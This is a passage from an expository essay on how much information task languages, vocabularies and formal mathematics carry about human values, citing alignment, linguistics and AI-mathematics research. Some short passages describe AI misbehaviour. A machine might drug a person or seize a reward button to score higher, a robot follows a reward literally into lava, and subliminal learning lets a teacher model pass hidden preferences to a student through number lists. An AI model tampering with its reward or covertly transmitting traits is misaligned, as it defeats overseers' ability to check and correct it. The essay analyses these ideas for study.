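The four codewords above give 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, so a fifth cannot be added. The terms of the sum behave like probabilities. In Claude Shannon's theory of communication, the code with the shortest average message gives each message a term close to its frequency. Giving a task a short codeword is therefore a guess that people will often ask for it.

Suppose the water company adds a one-bit button for PURIFY tap-water SAFE. The button uses up half the available codes, so the other 2,399 sentences now need about 12.2 bits each instead of 11.2. The change shortens the average message only if customers choose that sentence more than about 9% of the time.

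The list of 50 objects involves a much stronger guess. Naming one substance in a catalogue of 100 million takes 26.6 bits, while naming an object on the short list takes 5.6. Saving those 21 bits is equivalent to assuming that each listed object is 2 million times more likely to be wanted than it would be if every catalogue entry were equally likely. Choosing 50 entries out of 100 million takes about 1,100 bits if every possible list is equally likely, but it could take far fewer if the designer followed a simple rule, such as including the 50 substances that households buy most.

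General-purpose languages contain guesses of this kind too. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) sets out a theorem that a general-purpose computer fed random bits prints x with a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. So no language treats all tasks equally. But the guess may have little to do with people, since a language can favour repetitive tasks because it has a convenient command for repetition. Grünwald and Vitányi also note that the link between codes and probabilities is purely formal, because someone can use a code suited to different frequencies from those of the actual messages. Similarly, a designer who copied an old list may not believe the guess it contains.

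### The size of human values

Yudkowsky argues that all the judgments a person would make have a finite Kolmogorov complexity, because a brain is finite, but adds that this complexity need not be small. He doesn't give a figure.

The genome limits how much information people can inherit through their DNA. It has about 3 billion nucleotides of four kinds, so each carries at most 2 bits. That makes at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, which *Lost in translation* compares to an old compact disc. *A critique of pure learning*, a neuroscience paper, explains that this is far too little to list the connections in a human brain. There are about 10¹⁴ of them, and specifying where each one leads takes about 37 bits, so the list would be roughly 600,000 times longer than the genome. The genome must instead encode rules for wiring up the brain. Such rules can still produce quite specific reactions.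 *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the monkey's fear of snakes as an example.

Six billion bits is probably a very generous upper limit on innate values, since the same DNA has to build livers and kidneys. But it doesn't limit the values people learn. Young rats have an innate tendency to form maps of their surroundings, but they have to learn what each place is like. Similarly, if children are born with a tendency to care about fairness, they may still have to learn which ways of dividing a cake other people consider fair. The genome also does nothing without a cell to interpret it, and the 6 billion bits don't include whatever the cell contributes.

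For learned knowledge, the closest estimate concerns language. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that the average English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about how the language works, mostly the meanings of words. The total comes to nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years, but is only about 1/500 of the limit from the genome. Values might take more or less information than language. Some of the information probably overlaps, since anyone who knows what "cruel" and "fair" mean has learned something about what people care about.

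If values turn out to be about 12.5 million bits in size, an ordinary internet connection could transmit them in about a second, but nobody knows which bits to send. Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of the shortest description, not how hard it is to find, so a specification could be short by this measure and still be too hard for anyone to write.

### Pointing at a model of people

A machine that already has a detailed model of people might not need a description of their values. The user could send a message that amounts to "whatever these people want", so if M is the model, K(values | M) might be small even if K(values) is enormous. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, considered it plausible that a rule for working out values from evidence would be much shorter than the values themselves. But it added that, as of 2017, critics had immediately found faults in every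 formal proposal for such a rule.

Armstrong and Mindermann found a reason why this kind of pointing is hard. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where the reward function R represents what the person wants and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour, mistakes included. They then assume that a machine can predict perfectly what the person will do in every situation. Even so, many pairs fit the behaviour. Take a woman who drinks water every morning without knowing that it contains lead. The sensible explanation is that she wants to be healthy and is unaware of the danger, but these three fit her behaviour equally well:

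- She wants nothing at all, and simply behaves as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because all three add very little length to a program that already predicts her behaviour. There is also an explanation about as long as the sensible one in which she wants the opposite of everything she really wants and plans to achieve the opposite of her goals. A machine that accepted this explanation would predict her behaviour perfectly but do the worst thing possible for her.

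So the message has to include some assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, though these could be short. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation contains a lot of detail even for a machine that knows how the person behaves, partly because people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. But they hope that a few minimal assumptions would let a machine infer the rest from data. Their theorem covers only behaviour. A model of how a person's brain produces that behaviour would contain more information and might make pointing easier.

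A system that relies on pointing has to contain M. The message is short because the model holds the information about people, and the designers of a domain-restricted system wanted to leave that information out.

### The argument over language models

By 2023, it looked as though language models could serve as M, and Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that this should change some minds at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. In Barnett's account, MIRI researchers had presented two problems as hard: specifying a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as people do, and getting a machine to pursue what the function rates highly. He thought GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was close to solving the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get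 a reasonable answer. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

Some critics replied that MIRI had always been more worried about what a machine would want than about what it would understand. A machine with false beliefs makes bad predictions, so training tends to correct those beliefs, but a machine with the wrong goals can predict the world as well as any other. On this view, it can be hard to make a machine adopt complicated values even if it easily learns what they are. Others objected that trainers can penalise bad behaviour just as they penalise false statements.

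In his 2024 note on the burning-building story, Yudkowsky said he meant the algorithmic complexity of the values a machine would need. Barnett replied that if people had a reliable function for rating outcomes, a machine could have the simple goal of maximising that function's output. Yudkowsky answered that the function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If it is a person pressing a button, for example, the machine may find it can score higher by drugging the person or seizing the button. He added that even a perfect evaluator would not change the complexity of what has to get inside the machine.

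Barnett and Yudkowsky seem to be talking about different quantities. Barnett's evidence suggests that K(values | language model) is fairly small, while Yudkowsky's claim is about K(values), which training GPT-4 did not change. Both could be right, but Barnett's point matters a lot in practice, because people with a good language model don't have to write out every definition by hand.

It helps less with a domain-restricted system, because connecting a language model would give the system a human model. A designer could instead keep the language model separate, have it expand SAFE into a table of limits, and pass only the table to the purifier. The table would contain some information about people, but only what this task needs. This would probably not satisfy Kumar and Garrabrant, who wanted people, or systems that don't model people, to do the translation.

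### A claimed proof that nobody can fully specify harm

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) claims to prove that a complete specification of harm is impossible for any system if harm is defined outside the specification. If the proof worked, it would show that some human purposes can't be fully expressed in any task language, however large its vocabulary.

The paper describes a specification system as a set of possible states D, a set of classifications C (harmful or not harmful), rules that assign a classification to each state, and I, the information that the system encodes. O is the true classification of the states. H(O) is the entropy of O, which is how uncertain someone would be about the true classification before learning anything, in bits. I(O; I) is the mutual information between the truth and the specification. The central theorem says that if O is external to the system, then

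I(O; I) < H(O)

In the proof, O is external, so it contains information that is not in I. Perfect capture would require I(O; I) = H(O), but then I would fully determine O, and O could not contain that extra information.

Standard information theory only gives I(O; I) ≤ H(O), and the two sides can be equal. Suppose a health agency classes water as harmful if it contains more than 10 micrograms of lead per litre, and a designer copies the rule into a purifier. If half of the samples are over the limit, H(O) is 1 bit. The purifier's classification always matches the agency's, so I(O; I) is also 1 bit, although the agency is outside the purifier. The strict inequality doesn't follow from the definitions. It does follow if "external" means that O contains information missing from I, but then the proof is circular. Young acknowledges that the proof relies on assumptions about external reference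 that others could challenge, and writes the inequality with ≤ later in the paper.

A second argument in the paper uses "semantic entropy", which measures how widely people's interpretations of a word vary. "Harm", for example, might mean physical injury, emotional distress or economic damage. Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee a match with the truth if this entropy is above zero. In support, Young argues that because H(O) is above zero, the mutual information I(O; I) must be less than H(O). This doesn't follow, because a coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a written record of the result captures all of it.

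A weaker version of the claim does hold. If 70% of people would call a particular medical decision harmful and 30% would not, a rule that looks only at the decision leaves about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about what a randomly chosen person will say, whatever the rule contains. This limit applies to human doctors as much as to machines, since neither can agree with everybody.

The paper also proposes I(O; I) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning a better aligned system. But mutual information doesn't depend on what the labels mean. A purifier that allowed only the harmful treatments and blocked all the others would score a perfect 1, because you can tell from its decisions exactly which treatments are harmful. One that refused every treatment would score 0, even though it would never poison anyone. Many safe specifications also block some harmless things to be sure of blocking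 the harmful ones, so they don't need to classify every case correctly.

### Powerful optimisers and bounded tasks

People have to tell a weak machine only a limited amount. If it can produce only N different outcomes, they can mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable using N bits, however complicated their reasons are. For a purifier with 30 fixed programmes, this takes at most 30 bits, while ranking the programmes from best to worst takes about 108. If the right answers depend on whether the purifier is in a kitchen, an aquarium or a hospital, marking the programmes for all three settings takes up to 90 bits.

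Such lists become impossible when a machine can search for new things. A system that can design any protein of 300 amino acids has more than 10³⁹⁰ to choose from, so it needs a rule for judging proteins nobody has considered. A full description of human values, with a program to apply it, would provide such a rule. But a much shorter rule might work equally well, because most of what people care about, such as music, doesn't affect which protein they would want.

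Nobody has proved a lower limit on how much information a worthwhile task must contain for a machine that can do almost anything. Showing that human values take a hundred million bits to describe would not prove one, because the machine only needs some acceptable goal, and there may be many. Suppose a lock has 1,000 combinations and any of 125 will open it. Specifying one particular combination takes about 10 bits, but because one in eight works, a well-designed code needs only about 3 bits to narrow the choice to combinations that open the lock. Dalrymple's hypothesis implies that a fairly compact set of conditions could pick out safe outcomes in a similar way. Yudkowsky's examples of wishes that go wrong show that those wishes are too short, but not that every wish shorter than a description of human morality is unsafe.

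Much of the length of a bounded task may depend on what people plan to do with the result. A chemist who wants a molecule that binds to a certain human protein can pick out the protein with 14 bits, if the machine already has a list of human proteins and enough built-in chemistry to test for binding. That may be nearly enough if the molecule will stay in a test tube. If somebody will swallow it, the request also has to rule out molecules that damage the liver, the heart or an unborn child, and specify how much risk of each is acceptable.

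## Whether human interests can be read off a vocabulary

If a request for a molecule rules out damage to the liver, the heart and an unborn child, a pharmacologist can tell that somebody intends to swallow it, even though the request never mentions this. Kumar and Garrabrant's remark that tasks leak information about human motives is about inferences like this one. A reader might also learn something from the vocabulary alone, before anyone has used it to make a request. Linguists have the most experience with that kind of inference, because they have argued for more than a century about what a language's words reveal about its speakers.

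### Why frequent topics get precise words

On the efficient-communication account, a vocabulary is a compromise between simplicity and accuracy. Separate words for snow and ice let people be more precise than a single word for both, but speakers have to learn an extra word. Regier, Carstensen and Kemp (2016) explain in *Languages Support Efficient Communication about the Environment* that the extra word may be worth the effort if people use it often. If, to use invented numbers, learning the word takes 20 minutes and each use saves five seconds of explanation, a speaker recovers the learning time after 240 uses. Someone who mentions ice 300 times a year would do so within a year, while someone who mentions it twice a year would need 120 years.

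A reader could reverse this reasoning and take precise words as a sign of frequent need. The anthropologist Franz Boas noted that some Arctic languages have unrelated words for falling snow and snow on the ground. He similarly thought such distinctions must depend partly on "the chief interests of a people". Popular writers later inflated the number of snow words so much that many scholars now avoid the example.

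Regier and colleagues tested the idea by asking whether languages from warm places are more likely to use one word for both snow and ice, as Nahuatl does in Mexico. They considered only languages that can express both, since people who never see snow can be expected to have no word for it. In a survey of library reference works, 13 languages used one word and 37 used two. In a larger set of online word lists, the figures were 21 and 145. For a language at the average temperature for Nahuatl, 21.8 °C, their statistical models estimate a 31% chance of using one word in the first dataset and 26% in the second. At the average temperature for English, 8.7 °C, the chances are 9% and 3%.

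We can use these figures to roughly estimate how much a reader would learn about a climate from the words for snow and ice. Suppose the reader knows only that a language comes from a place with one of those two temperatures, each equally likely. Finding a single word for both snow and ice raises the probability of the warmer place from 50% to 78% on the first set of figures, or 90% on the second. But most languages have separate words, and finding them lowers the probability only to 43%. On average, the reader learns less than a tenth of a bit.

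The linguist Geoffrey Pullum suggested that Arctic hunters might treat snow as a constant background and seldom discuss it, much as beach bums need only one word for sand. Regier and colleagues tested this using Twitter messages. People in colder places mentioned snow and ice more often, both across 18 languages and among English speakers in 25 American urban areas.

### Colours that people need to mention

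Colour is a better test, because researchers can show everyone the same samples. Gibson, Futrell and colleagues (2017), in *Color naming across languages reflects color use*, measured how well a listener could work out from a word which of 80 coloured chips the speaker had in mind. If everybody uses a word for the same 8 chips and no others, the listener is left with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. A word for 32 chips leaves 5 bits. People don't all use the same words, so the full measure for a chip c is an average over every word w that someone might choose:

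S(c) = Σ P(w | c) × log₂(1 / P(c | w))

Gibson and colleagues measured how precisely people communicate colours, using an existing survey of 110 languages and new data from speakers of English, Bolivian Spanish and Tsimane', the language of an Amazonian people who farm, hunt and forage. In every language, people communicated warm colours such as red and yellow more precisely than blues and greens. To find out why, the researchers analysed 20,000 photographs in which people had marked the main object. Objects tended to be warm-coloured and backgrounds cool, so languages may be precise about warm colours because people mostly talk about objects. The researchers acknowledge that the cause could run the other way, since fruit may have evolved warm colours because primates notice them.

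Tsimane' colour words left an average of 4.88 bits of uncertainty, compared with 3.80 for English. Tsimane' speakers were also much less likely than English speakers to use a colour word when naming two objects that differed only in colour, though they used one more often for manufactured things such as cups than for fruit and vegetables. Gibson and colleagues take this as support for the idea that industry makes colour words more useful.

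In *What we talk about when we talk about colors*, Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) inferred how often speakers of 130 languages need to mention each colour. They treated naming as a compression problem. An efficient vocabulary minimizes the mutual information I(X; X̂) between the colour a speaker has in mind, X, and the word, X̂, while keeping the average error in the listener's guess below a tolerable level. The error is the squared distance between the true colour and the word's central colour, on a scale designed to match how different colours look to people.

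The need to mention different colours can be inferred from each word's central colour, the shade speakers pick as its best example. Suppose a word covers five shades, numbered 1 to 5. If people mention all five equally often, the centre is 3. If speakers pick shade 4 as the best example, they probably mention the higher-numbered shades more. Many patterns of need could produce the same best examples, so Twomey and colleagues chose the most even pattern that fitted them. Averaged over all the languages, the inferred need to mention some colours, such as bright yellows and reds, was up to 36 times greater than for others, such as browns and pale blue-greens. It was also greater for the colours of ripe fruit in the diets of monkeys and apes than for those of unripe fruit.

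They then predicted which word speakers would use for each of 330 chips, data they had not used to infer the needs. Using the inferred needs gave better predictions than assuming equal needs in 84% of the 110 languages tested. This is good evidence that a vocabulary can be used to infer something about what its speakers talk about. It is harder to interpret what the inferred needs show about a particular community. Languages from the same ecological region had needs that were only about 8% more similar, and most of the differences between languages remain unexplained.

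A reader can also mistake an effect of biology for a sign of people's interests. Many languages have one word for both green and blue, which linguists call "grue". Such languages are more common where ultraviolet light is strong, and Josserand and colleagues (2021) argued that exposure to this light is an important cause. Hardy, Werner and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *Sunlight exposure cannot explain "grue" languages*. They cited earlier experiments on ageing lenses and colour vision, and preferred an explanation based on what different cultures need to communicate. If Josserand and colleagues are right, the lack of a separate word for blue may reveal more about speakers' eyes than about their interests.

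### From topics to wishes

*A computational analysis of lexical elaboration across languages* (2025), by Temuulen Khishigsuren and colleagues, extends this kind of reading to almost any subject, using 1,574 bilingual dictionaries. A language's score for a concept is the proportion of its dictionary entries that mention it, according to Scientific American. The scores confirmed 147 of 163 claims from earlier literature about which languages have unusually many words for something. The same approach could rank the subjects of an engineered vocabulary, but dictionaries reflect their compilers as well as their speakers, so one written by a botanist would probably overrepresent plants.

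Frequent use also helps to explain which concepts get a word. *Usage frequency predicts lexicalization across languages* reports that this pattern holds fairly well for more than a thousand concepts. But interest in a subject isn't the only reason people create words. They also tend to create them when reusing an old word would cause confusion, according to UPF's *Why do both birds and planes have wings* (2026), a university press release about a study of 1,995 languages.

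All these methods recover the topics people talk about rather than what they want. If a language has twenty words for flood, we can infer that its speakers talk about floods, but not whether they fear floods or depend on them to water their fields. Most readers would guess correctly because they already know a good deal about people and farming. An instruction in a task language is more direct evidence of what people want, because somebody wrote it to get something.

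### A stated objective as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, made this idea formal. Earlier researchers had inferred what people want from how they behave. Inverse reward design instead treats the reward function that somebody writes for a machine as evidence of what that person wants, rather than as a definition of it. A reader first estimates how likely a designer with given wishes would be to write the stated reward:

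P(stated reward | true wishes) ∝ exp(β × value)

Here "value" is how well a machine that follows the stated reward would do, judged by the designer's true wishes, in the environment the designer had in mind. The number β represents the designer's competence. The reader then multiplies the result by how plausible each set of wishes was to begin with, which gives a probability for each set.

Suppose a designer writes an objective for a purifier that penalises lead but not arsenic. The reader starts out 90% sure that the designer minds arsenic, sets β at 3, and considers only two possible objectives, one that penalises arsenic and one that doesn't. If the designer had arsenic-laden water in mind, omitting the penalty would be worth 0 to someone who minds arsenic, and including it would be worth 1. A designer who minds would then omit it only about 5% of the time. One who doesn't mind would value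 both objectives equally and omit it half the time. After seeing the omission, the reader would be only 46% sure that the designer minds arsenic.

But if the designer considered only arsenic-free water, both objectives would have worked equally well. Each type of designer would omit the penalty half the time, so the reader stays 90% sure. A reader can therefore draw different conclusions from the same words, depending on what they know about the circumstances in which the words were written.

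Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot crossing a map. Its designer had considered dirt, grass and a target, but the robot then met lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove into the lava. The reward gave no information about lava, so a robot that reasoned about the designer chose routes that would be acceptable even under the worst plausible interpretation. In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, yet it still avoided lava more often than the literal robot did. The drawback is that such a robot also avoids pleasant surprises, such as a pot of gold.

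The method needs a lot of background information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists what the reader must already know, including the options the designer chose from and how the machine would behave under the stated reward. The reader also needs a starting opinion about which wishes are plausible. Without this information, a reader has the same difficulty as the outsider who sees that the water company's menu omits taste but can't tell whether anyone considered it.

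### Ninety-eight invented games

The best evidence on how much a grammar conveys by itself comes from a study of games. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Davidson, Todd and colleagues asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom full of toys and invent a single-player game. They collected 98 usable games and translated each by hand into a small formal language based on PDDL. Each program describes what the player has to do and how to score it, so a computer can follow someone's actions and award points.

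The games reflected common sense, though nobody had asked for it. People threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody stacked balls. One person who proposed throwing a large beach ball specified that it should land on the bin, because it wouldn't fit inside. The grammar doesn't require common sense, so it allows a program to check whether a bin is inside a ball, or to end a game after five throws while awarding points only for blocks on a desk.

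To test how often the grammar alone produces coherent programs, Davidson and colleagues generated 6,144,000 programs from it at random. They then checked each program for basic coherence, such as whether it uses everything it defines and avoids redundant conditions. All 98 human games passed, but only 11 of the random programs did, or about one in 560,000. Passing the check therefore requires roughly 19 bits of selection beyond the random procedure. Even this low pass rate overstates how often the grammar alone would produce coherent programs, because the procedure used each rule and word about as often as people had.

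Their full model did much better. It scored each program on 89 features, using weights learned from the human games and deliberately damaged copies of them. It then searched for varied programs with high scores. Two features used recordings of what people had done in the room. Without those two, the share of generated games in which people had achieved every part fell from 76% to 29%. A hundred people who rated a selection of the games found no clear difference between the human games and the model's games of the same broad types, but they rated the model's games of new types as less human-like and less fun to play.

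What makes these goals human therefore seems to lie mostly in which programs people write, and much less in the rules for writing them. A reader could still learn something about people's games from the grammar. Davidson and colleagues began with PDDL and changed it whenever a game contained something it couldn't express, so comparing the two languages could show which additions the games required. The list of objects would also suggest throwing games to anybody who knows what people do with a ball and a bin, but a reader without that knowledge would have no reason to expect the ball to go in the bin.

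### A preference hidden in numbers

A list of numbers can be meaningless to one reader and informative to another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as the cat, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and trained a second model, the student, on them. After this training, the student was more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal, although nothing in that training data mentioned animals.

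The student was usually a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when teacher and student came from different base models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe a supporting finding by Schrodi and colleagues that the preference is transmitted through the few places where the teacher and the student would have chosen different digits. If researchers exclude those places from training, the effect disappears. Someone who doesn't know what the unmodified model would have written can't tell that a 7 has replaced a 4.

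Even a student model closely related to its teacher can fail to pick up the teacher's trait. Nief and colleagues trained students with LoRA, a method that leaves the original network fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. The effect was strongest when this set was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they retrained the whole network. It also depended on the opening instruction. One student was trained on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves, under an instruction that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals under the same instruction, but in only 0.9% when the instruction called it Qwen, its real name. Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results from OpenAI models whose training method outsiders can't inspect, so the effect may be less fragile in those models.

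In these experiments, the teacher's choice of numbers carried its preference for wolves, just as a customer's choice among the 2,400 sentences can reveal something that the list doesn't. The experiments therefore don't show that the vocabulary of digits itself contains the preference. But they do undermine the assumption that a task language is free of human purposes if people can't see any in it.

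### Information for a particular reader

The mutual information between a vocabulary and human values, as defined for strings of bits, leaves the reader out. To include one, let W be what people want, V the vocabulary and R whatever the reader already knows. The most that the reader can learn about W from V is, on average,

I(V; W | R) = H(W | R) − H(W | V, R)

The first term is the reader's uncertainty in bits before seeing the vocabulary, and the second is what remains afterwards.

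Suppose a company makes a purifier either for babies' bottles or for aquariums, with equal probability. It labels the purifier's only button A for one purpose and B for the other, and tosses a coin to decide which letter stands for which. An outsider who sees the letter A learns 0 bits about the purpose, while an employee who knows how the coin landed learns 1 bit. The salesperson who took the order also learns 0 bits, because they already knew the purpose. Background knowledge can therefore increase what a reader learns from a vocabulary or leave nothing to learn, so the amount can be measured only for a specified reader.

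The same applies to the table of limits behind SAFE. A toxicologist would learn little about people from it, since toxicologists already know that people drink water and that lead harms them. A system that knows only inorganic chemistry would also learn little, because it knows too little to see the table as more than a list of substances and numbers. A system that also knows biochemistry might notice that many of the substances interfere with the same enzymes, and infer that the limits protect some organism that has those enzymes. It might also estimate how much the organism drinks by comparing the limits with toxic doses.

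Renaming SAFE as "condition 4" would hide its purpose only from readers who rely on the name, because anyone who can run the test behind it on enough samples can reconstruct the limits. The formula also assumes a reader who draws every conclusion the evidence supports, so real readers will usually learn less. But a domain-restricted system that remembers earlier requests can interpret each new one in light of them. A limit on lead that meant nothing to it at first may become informative after somebody asks for a medicine that is safe for the kidneys.

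## Formal mathematics as a test of a language with few human words

A request that mentions lead and kidneys gives an attentive system clues about its human purpose. Mathematicians can state most of their problems without such words. Standard set theory has variables, logical symbols such as "and", "not" and "for every", an equals sign, and one relation, ∈, which means "is a member of". Formal mathematics is therefore the hardest case for the view that every worthwhile task needs human categories, because that view implies that nobody could write a worthwhile problem in this language.

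### Numbers made from sets

To talk about numbers in this language, mathematicians first build them out of sets. In John von Neumann's scheme, 0 is the empty set, 1 is the set whose only member is 0, and 2 is the set whose members are 0 and 1. Saying that x is the number 1 then takes 16 symbols:

∀y(y ∈ x ↔ ∀z¬(z ∈ y))

In words, the members of x are exactly the things that have no members, and only the empty set has none. Fractions, curves and infinite-dimensional spaces take more work, but the method is the same.

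Applying ∈ requires no sensor or trained classifier. Zave and Jackson pointed out that chains of definitions in software end in informal descriptions, which people have to interpret. In set theory the chains end in ∈ and some axioms, and a program can check a proof from those axioms without consulting anything outside it. People still chose some of the definitions. Ernst Zermelo defined 2 as the set whose only member is 1, while von Neumann defined it as the set containing 0 and 1. Arithmetic is the same under both definitions, and the choice between them reveals very little about what people want.

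A very small vocabulary can make statements extremely long, though. The best-known case comes from Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics from set theory. In *The ineffable name of 1*, Mathias (1999) examined a definition of the number 1 from a 1956 Bourbaki footnote. Bourbaki had suggested that writing it out in full would take some tens of thousands of symbols. Mathias found that it takes 4,523,659,424,929 symbols, not counting the links that show which symbols belong together. At 3,000 symbols a page, that is about 1.5 billion pages.

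Most of this length comes from copying. Bourbaki's language has no basic symbol for "there is". Instead, it uses an operator, τ, to name an object that satisfies a condition R, if any object does. "There is an x such that R" then means that this object satisfies R, which is written by replacing each x in R with τ and a copy of R. Suppose R has 10 symbols, of which 3 are x and 3 are y. Adding "there is an x" produces 40 symbols, 12 of which are y, and then adding "there is a y" produces 520.

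The total also depends heavily on small decisions. The early version treated ordered pairs as basic. Solovay (1998) calculated that building them from sets instead, by Kazimierz Kuratowski's standard method, lengthens the term for 1 to about 2.41 × 10⁵⁴ symbols. So the trillions of symbols don't measure how hard it is to define 1 using only membership, which von Neumann's scheme does in a line. Nor do they measure information, because a short program could print the whole term from Bourbaki's footnote and the rules for expanding it.

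### Libraries of definitions

Definitions let mathematicians reuse an expression without copying it out. If each of 40 definitions after the first uses the previous one twice, the last expands to about 550 billion copies of the first, but a mathematician can write all 40 on one page and then use only the name of the last one.

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check. It rests on type theory rather than set theory, but definitions do the same job in both. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives its large library of verified mathematics, Mathlib, as the main reason for using it. With the library loaded, Fermat's Last Theorem takes two lines:

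```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, a > 0 → b > 0 → n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

This is so short only because someone had already defined ℕ, addition and powers. Human experts check Mathlib's definitions and choose them partly for convenience. Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0, for example, because division is easier to handle in proofs if it always returns a value. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, who build such libraries, make the origin claim in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), which describes the pleasure of adjusting concepts until they are more elegant, more efficient and "better suited to our purposes". But once the definitions are in place, Lean applies them without any information about those purposes.

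People are harder to remove from the job of checking that a formal statement matches what its author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem without the conditions that a and b are above zero. Lean accepts it as a statement, but it is false, because ℕ includes 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would notice this at once, but other statements are much harder to read. One formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib.

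The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, needs about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. They come from an AI-generated library, and according to Xena, there was no known claim as of November 2026 that anyone had checked them all. The best evidence that the statement is right is that a machine proved it. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail. The proof would not catch the opposite error, because a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove.

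Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers translated into Lean, similarly warns that Lean has checked the proofs, but people still need to verify that the statements match the originals. So a problem can be stated exactly without describing what people want, but a person who wants a particular problem solved has to recognise it in the formal text.

### What the results of 2026 test

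On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the manuscripts covered roughly one in eleven. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. Of the 290 results with code that Xena discusses, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

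The most striking result for a task language concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the full Riemann hypothesis, that every zero in question has a real part of exactly 1/2. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

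These tasks are among the most worthwhile in mathematics, and some can be stated in a few lines without mentioning a person, a preference or even a physical object. A task can therefore be worthwhile without having human categories in its statement. Proofs can also be checked without people. OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up is mostly incomprehensible as prose, Avigad and colleagues say, yet its Lean version left little doubt that the result is correct. Proof checkers can have bugs, and Lean had one in 2026, but fixing them doesn't require describing what people care about.

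The results are much weaker evidence of what a system with no knowledge of people could do. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models learn from human writing, and their proofs reflect it. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks, and two papers that had developed it, in the solutions to two very different problems. A system given only axioms would have had to reinvent the trick. Perhaps it could, but nobody tested this in October.

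People also chose the problems. A set theorist's language can state every sum of two whole numbers below 1,000, but nobody wants those million true statements proved. According to Anderson's *Mathematics in the Dark Forest* (2026), an open problem is usually one that a respected mathematician "liked enough to write down". Until the late summer of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from questions posed by one man, Paul Erdős. Even djbinder's count depends on human attention, because it ranks problems by how often papers mention them.

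A reader could therefore learn a fair amount about mathematicians from a list of 4,000 such problems, such as which subjects they find deep and how much they care about primes, but very little about what they eat or fear, or how to flatter them. For someone worried about manipulation, the kind of information the list reveals about people matters more than whether it reveals any at all.

### AM and Lisp

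If choosing is the human part, the obvious experiment is to let a program choose. Douglas Lenat tried this in the 1970s with AM, a program that looked for new concepts instead of proving theorems that somebody had set. *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* describes how AM began with about a hundred very incomplete concepts from elementary set theory, such as union. It used some 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, to propose small jobs, such as generalising a concept that had turned out to be useful, and queued each job with reasons for thinking it worthwhile. Within an hour it had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers, as well as the theorem that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way.

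AM stored its concepts as short programs in Lisp, a language built around lists, and often made new concepts by altering old programs. This Lisp program tests whether two lists are the same:

```
(defun same (x y)
  (if (or (atom x) (atom y))
      (eq x y)
      (and (same (car x) (car y))
           (same (cdr x) (cdr y)))))
```

Here `car` means the first item in a list and `cdr` means the rest. The program compares the first items, then the rest, until it reaches the end of a list. Deleting the line that compares the first items, while keeping the brackets balanced, leaves a program that tests only whether the lists have the same length. AM made essentially this change, and the idea of "same length" led it to numbers.

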